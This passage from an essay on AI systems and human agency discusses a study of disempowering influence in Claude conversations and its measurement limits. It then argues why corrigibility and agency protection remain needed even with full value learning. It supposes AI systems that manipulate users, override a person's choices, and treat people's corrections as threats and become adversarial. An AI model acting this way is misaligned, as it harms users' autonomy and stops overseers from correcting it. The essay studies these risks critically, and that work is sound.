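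Sharma and colleagues looked for signs, such as regret, that the potential had led to actual harm. For example, some people had sent messages that Claude wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements.

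The last result is hard to interpret. People may not come back to tell Claude what they regret, so Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound. Regret could also miss changes in values, because someone whose values have changed completely may be pleased with the result, like the woman whom manipulators turned into a killer. A test that relies on regret is therefore best at detecting influence that didn't change what the person cares about.

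The ratings may also be less precise than they seem. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". But a rater who called every conversation "mild" would also be within one level unless the human chose "severe", so whether 95% is impressive depends on how many severe cases the test set contained.

The study also found a problem for methods that rely on people's immediate reactions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues think this may show a conflict between what people like now and what is good for their agency later, but they allow that people may want to defer to an assistant. A system that uses such ratings to learn what influence people accept may learn that they like being told what to do. It would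 be better to use what people say about influence when they have time to think, although designers would then have to decide which of people's opinions to trust.

### Learning everything a person values

Someone who finds these methods too limited could instead try to give AI systems a full model of human values. One commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that corrigibility will work for systems vastly more intelligent than people, and thinks developers will have to give systems the right values before they become that intelligent. Armstrong thinks a more modest goal adds little once a system has worked out human values.

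He is right that the two goals would often recommend the same thing. If Maya cares strongly about choosing her own career, a system that knew this would usually let her choose. But it would weigh that wish against everything else she cares about. Suppose the system knows that she will regret retraining, and that by her own standards the regret slightly outweighs her wish to decide for herself. A system that maximises her values would try to stop her, whereas one that protects her agency would only warn her. So even perfect knowledge of her values wouldn't make the modest goal of protecting her agency redundant. Which goal is better depends on how much authority she should have over her own life, which is a moral question.

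The modest goal has a clearer advantage when the system might be mistaken. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of guessing correctly what Maya wants on each of her ten matters, independently of the others. If it acts on all ten guesses, the chance that it gets at least one wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If she has told it that she reserves six of the matters and it guesses only about the other four, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%. She may make mistakes about the six herself, but she can correct them without persuading the system.

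Christiano argues that it is also dangerous for a system to protect people's control only because doing so serves the values it has learned. If its estimate of those values is slightly wrong, it will at some point treat their attempts to correct it as a threat to what they really want, and become their adversary. A system that treats staying open to correction as a goal in itself could have the same mistaken estimate and still let people correct it.

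Herd adds that a system that serves people's future values would have almost unlimited freedom to push them into a future they will approve of once they get there. Where someone's values aren't settled yet, as with the billionaire's views on charity, there may be no fact for the system to learn.

Learning more about people's values could still reduce manipulation. In *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, Armstrong points out that the closer a system's values are to ours, the less it will need to manipulate us. An assistant that aims to help Maya get the career she wants has less reason to mislead her than one that earns a commission from accountancy firms. But he also expects friendly systems to have an incentive to manipulate people, because any system that cares about us will try to make us happy, and changing our minds is one way to do that. Even a system with a full model of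 our values would therefore need limits on how it may influence people.
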